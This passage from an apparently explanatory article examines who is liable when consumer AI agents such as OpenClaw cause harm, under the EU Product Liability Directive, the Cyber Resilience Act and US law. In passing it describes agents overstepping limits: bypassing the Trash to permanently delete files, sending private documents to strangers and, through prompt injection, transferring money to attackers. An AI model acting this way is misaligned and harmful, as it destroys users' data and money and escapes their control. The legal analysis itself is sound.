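The dispute would probably centre on the fourth step, where a non-expert has good arguments. Warnings alone do not make a defective product safe, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as misuse caused by a lapse of concentration. A company will also struggle to argue that customers should have expected an agent to bypass the Trash if it told them they needn't know what an "agent" is.

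The vendor could reply that the user connected the folder and perhaps clicked "Allow", or that the public knows AI makes mistakes. No court has applied the new test to an agent, so nobody knows how many wrong deletions it would take for an agent to count as defective.

Disclosure by vendors could help users almost as much as compensation. Most victims so far have had to rely on the agent's account of what it did, and the vendor may have better records.

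If a defect lets a prompt injection succeed, the attacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the user. A vendor escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. That would be difficult to argue for accidental deletion or prompt injection, since vendors already warn about both.

#### What the directive leaves out

| What the agent does | Compensation under the directive |
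|---|---|
| Deletes family photos that the user can't restore | Yes, for material losses |
| Deletes family photos that a free backup restores | Normally none |
| Deletes client files or lecture notes | None, because the user needs them for work |
| Sends a private document to a stranger | None, though data protection law may help |
| Transfers $1,000 to an attacker | None, because the loss is purely financial |

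The exclusion for work covers data that people use even partly for professional purposes. Under these rules, a law professor like Baude would get no compensation for his notes, and a self-employed decorator who keeps photos of finished jobs among holiday photos would get none for the job photos. EU lawmakers chose this limit because they feared too many lawsuits, but it excludes much of the data people give to agents.

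Compensation for lost photos may also be disappointing. A recovery firm's bill is a material loss, but 15 years of family pictures have little market value, and compensation for distress depends on national law. The reform removes the €500 that claimants previously had to pay towards property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). That should help people with modest recovery bills, but a backup is still better than a claim because it returns the photos.

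### When the rules begin, and where

The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024 and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to change their laws, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a correction to the original text fixed that date.

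EU countries have moved at very different speeds to adopt the new Product Liability Directive. *Transposition Time Updates* (2026), from the law firm CMS, reports the first national adoption around the new year, but Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* describes little progress in many states by June. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria is late. Januschewsky found on 4 December that it had a ministry draft but no government bill before parliament.

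From 9 December, German consumers can claim for lost data, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), an article on a German Apple news site. Austrians with the same loss may have to wait until their country implements the EU directive, because consumers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until then, they would have to rely on Austria's 1988 law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

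Today's agents are already on the market, so the old rules will continue to apply to them after the start date unless a company substantially modifies them. An update can count as a substantial modification if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. An ordinary bug fix wouldn't count, but an update that gave a file-sorting agent control of the user's bank account probably would. Vendors change their agents so often that many will soon come under the new rules, but a user whose agent deletes their photos in January may first have to argue about which version did it.

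### Free software and secure defaults

The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. This probably protects the volunteers behind OpenClaw, but not everybody who profits from it. A company that builds free software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the free part too. Januschewsky thinks, but isn't certain, that the exemption also wouldn't cover a business that offers a free tool on its website. If so, companies such as NVIDIA and Microsoft, which offer ways to run OpenClaw more safely, could face more liability than the people who wrote it.

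OpenClaw's users might also have a claim against the company that supplies the model, since a commercial model is itself a product. But they would need to show that the model was defective, and the company would probably blame OpenClaw for leaving the sandbox off.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is meant to make products safer before anyone gets hurt. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Manufacturers must now send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The Act covers apps and computer programs as well as devices.

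From 11 December 2027, the Act as adopted requires manufacturers to supply consumer products in a secure default configuration and let users reset them to it. This is its most useful rule for non-experts, because they could return to safe settings without knowing which ones they had changed. Non-commercial open-source software is exempt. Organisations that give lasting support to open-source projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties, such as keeping a security policy.

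The Act should also help people who sue, because courts presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent the damage that occurred. But the Act's rules concern cybersecurity, so they apply much more clearly to a setup that opens an agent's control page to the whole internet than to an agent that misreads a folder called "temp". A vendor could probably meet all the Act's requirements and still sell an agent that permanently deletes files by mistake.

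Some European politicians want to go further. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by somebody's fault, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for trying again. Lawmakers are divided, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

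The comparison with a charger works for damage the manufacturer could have prevented through better design. It works less well when an agent deletes exactly the folder its owner named and the owner regrets it, because a charger doesn't take instructions like that.

The Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. According to Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, it would cover dark patterns, meaning designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. If adopted, the act might apply to menus that make it too easy to drop every safeguard.

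### American law

The United States has no federal equivalent of the European directive. American courts disagree about whether software is a product, and they often reject product liability claims for purely financial losses. The liability caps in vendors' terms therefore matter more for American users.

The main federal consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission Act, bans unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The avoidance condition suits non-experts well, because someone who can't read a command can't reasonably avoid what it does. A vendor would answer that anyone can keep a backup or connect a smaller folder. That answer is fairly strong if the app showed this advice when the user connected the folder, but weak if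 the advice was only on a help page.

The ban on deception could apply if a company advertised an agent as safe for beginners when its default settings were not safe. Only the government can sue under the federal Act, but individuals can sue under similar laws in many states.

American law generally protects bank customers against unauthorised electronic transfers, but not against transfers made by someone they gave their login to, unless they have told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. It isn't settled whether an AI agent counts as such a person. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login will bear the losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A user who typed a bank password into an agent's browser could therefore find that neither the bank nor the vendor will cover the loss.

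### Warnings from regulators

The clearest official warning to consumers came from the Dutch data protection authority. PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a Trojan horse for hackers* reports that on 12 February 2026 the authority formally warned against using OpenClaw and similar open-source agents, citing major risks of data breaches, account takeovers and unauthorised remote access.

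Hong Kong's privacy commissioner also issued a statement expressing concern that OpenClaw and other agents may ask for extensive permissions. CUHK's *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks* passed the statement on to university staff and students.

Telling people to avoid a product suits non-experts much better than telling them how to secure it, because they can follow the advice completely without installing anything or understanding the reasons for it. But the advice helps only people who see it, and it becomes less useful as safer versions appear. Someone who read the Dutch warning in February would not know from it that OpenClaw has since tightened its network settings but still leaves the sandbox off.

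A data protection authority may have little else to offer here, because it normally acts against organisations that handle people's data, and a person running OpenClaw on their own laptop isn't one. In a reply published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government points to other EU laws. One is the AI Act, which requires companies whose models have high-impact capabilities to identify and reduce systemic risks. The government mentions far-reaching autonomy as a possible source of such risks. This duty doesn't apply to a volunteer who chooses OpenClaw's default settings.

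### Why nobody seems to have sued

Nobody seems to have publicly reported a lawsuit or settlement over personal files that a consumer agent deleted, but that doesn't show that users have no claim. Davidov and Baude got their files back, which leaves little to sue for, and most other losses are probably too small to justify hiring a lawyer. A vendor may also have settled complaints privately.

Small claims are more practical when people can bring them jointly, and the directive lets another person or body claim on behalf of several victims where EU or national law permits it. A consumer organisation could collect a few hundred cases of the same fault, ask the vendor for its records and pay one expert to examine them. Individual users would need to notice the loss, keep the agent's messages and any recovery bill, and start proceedings within three years of learning about the damage, the defect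 and the company responsible. Most people could do this without technical help if someone told them to save the evidence before deleting the session.
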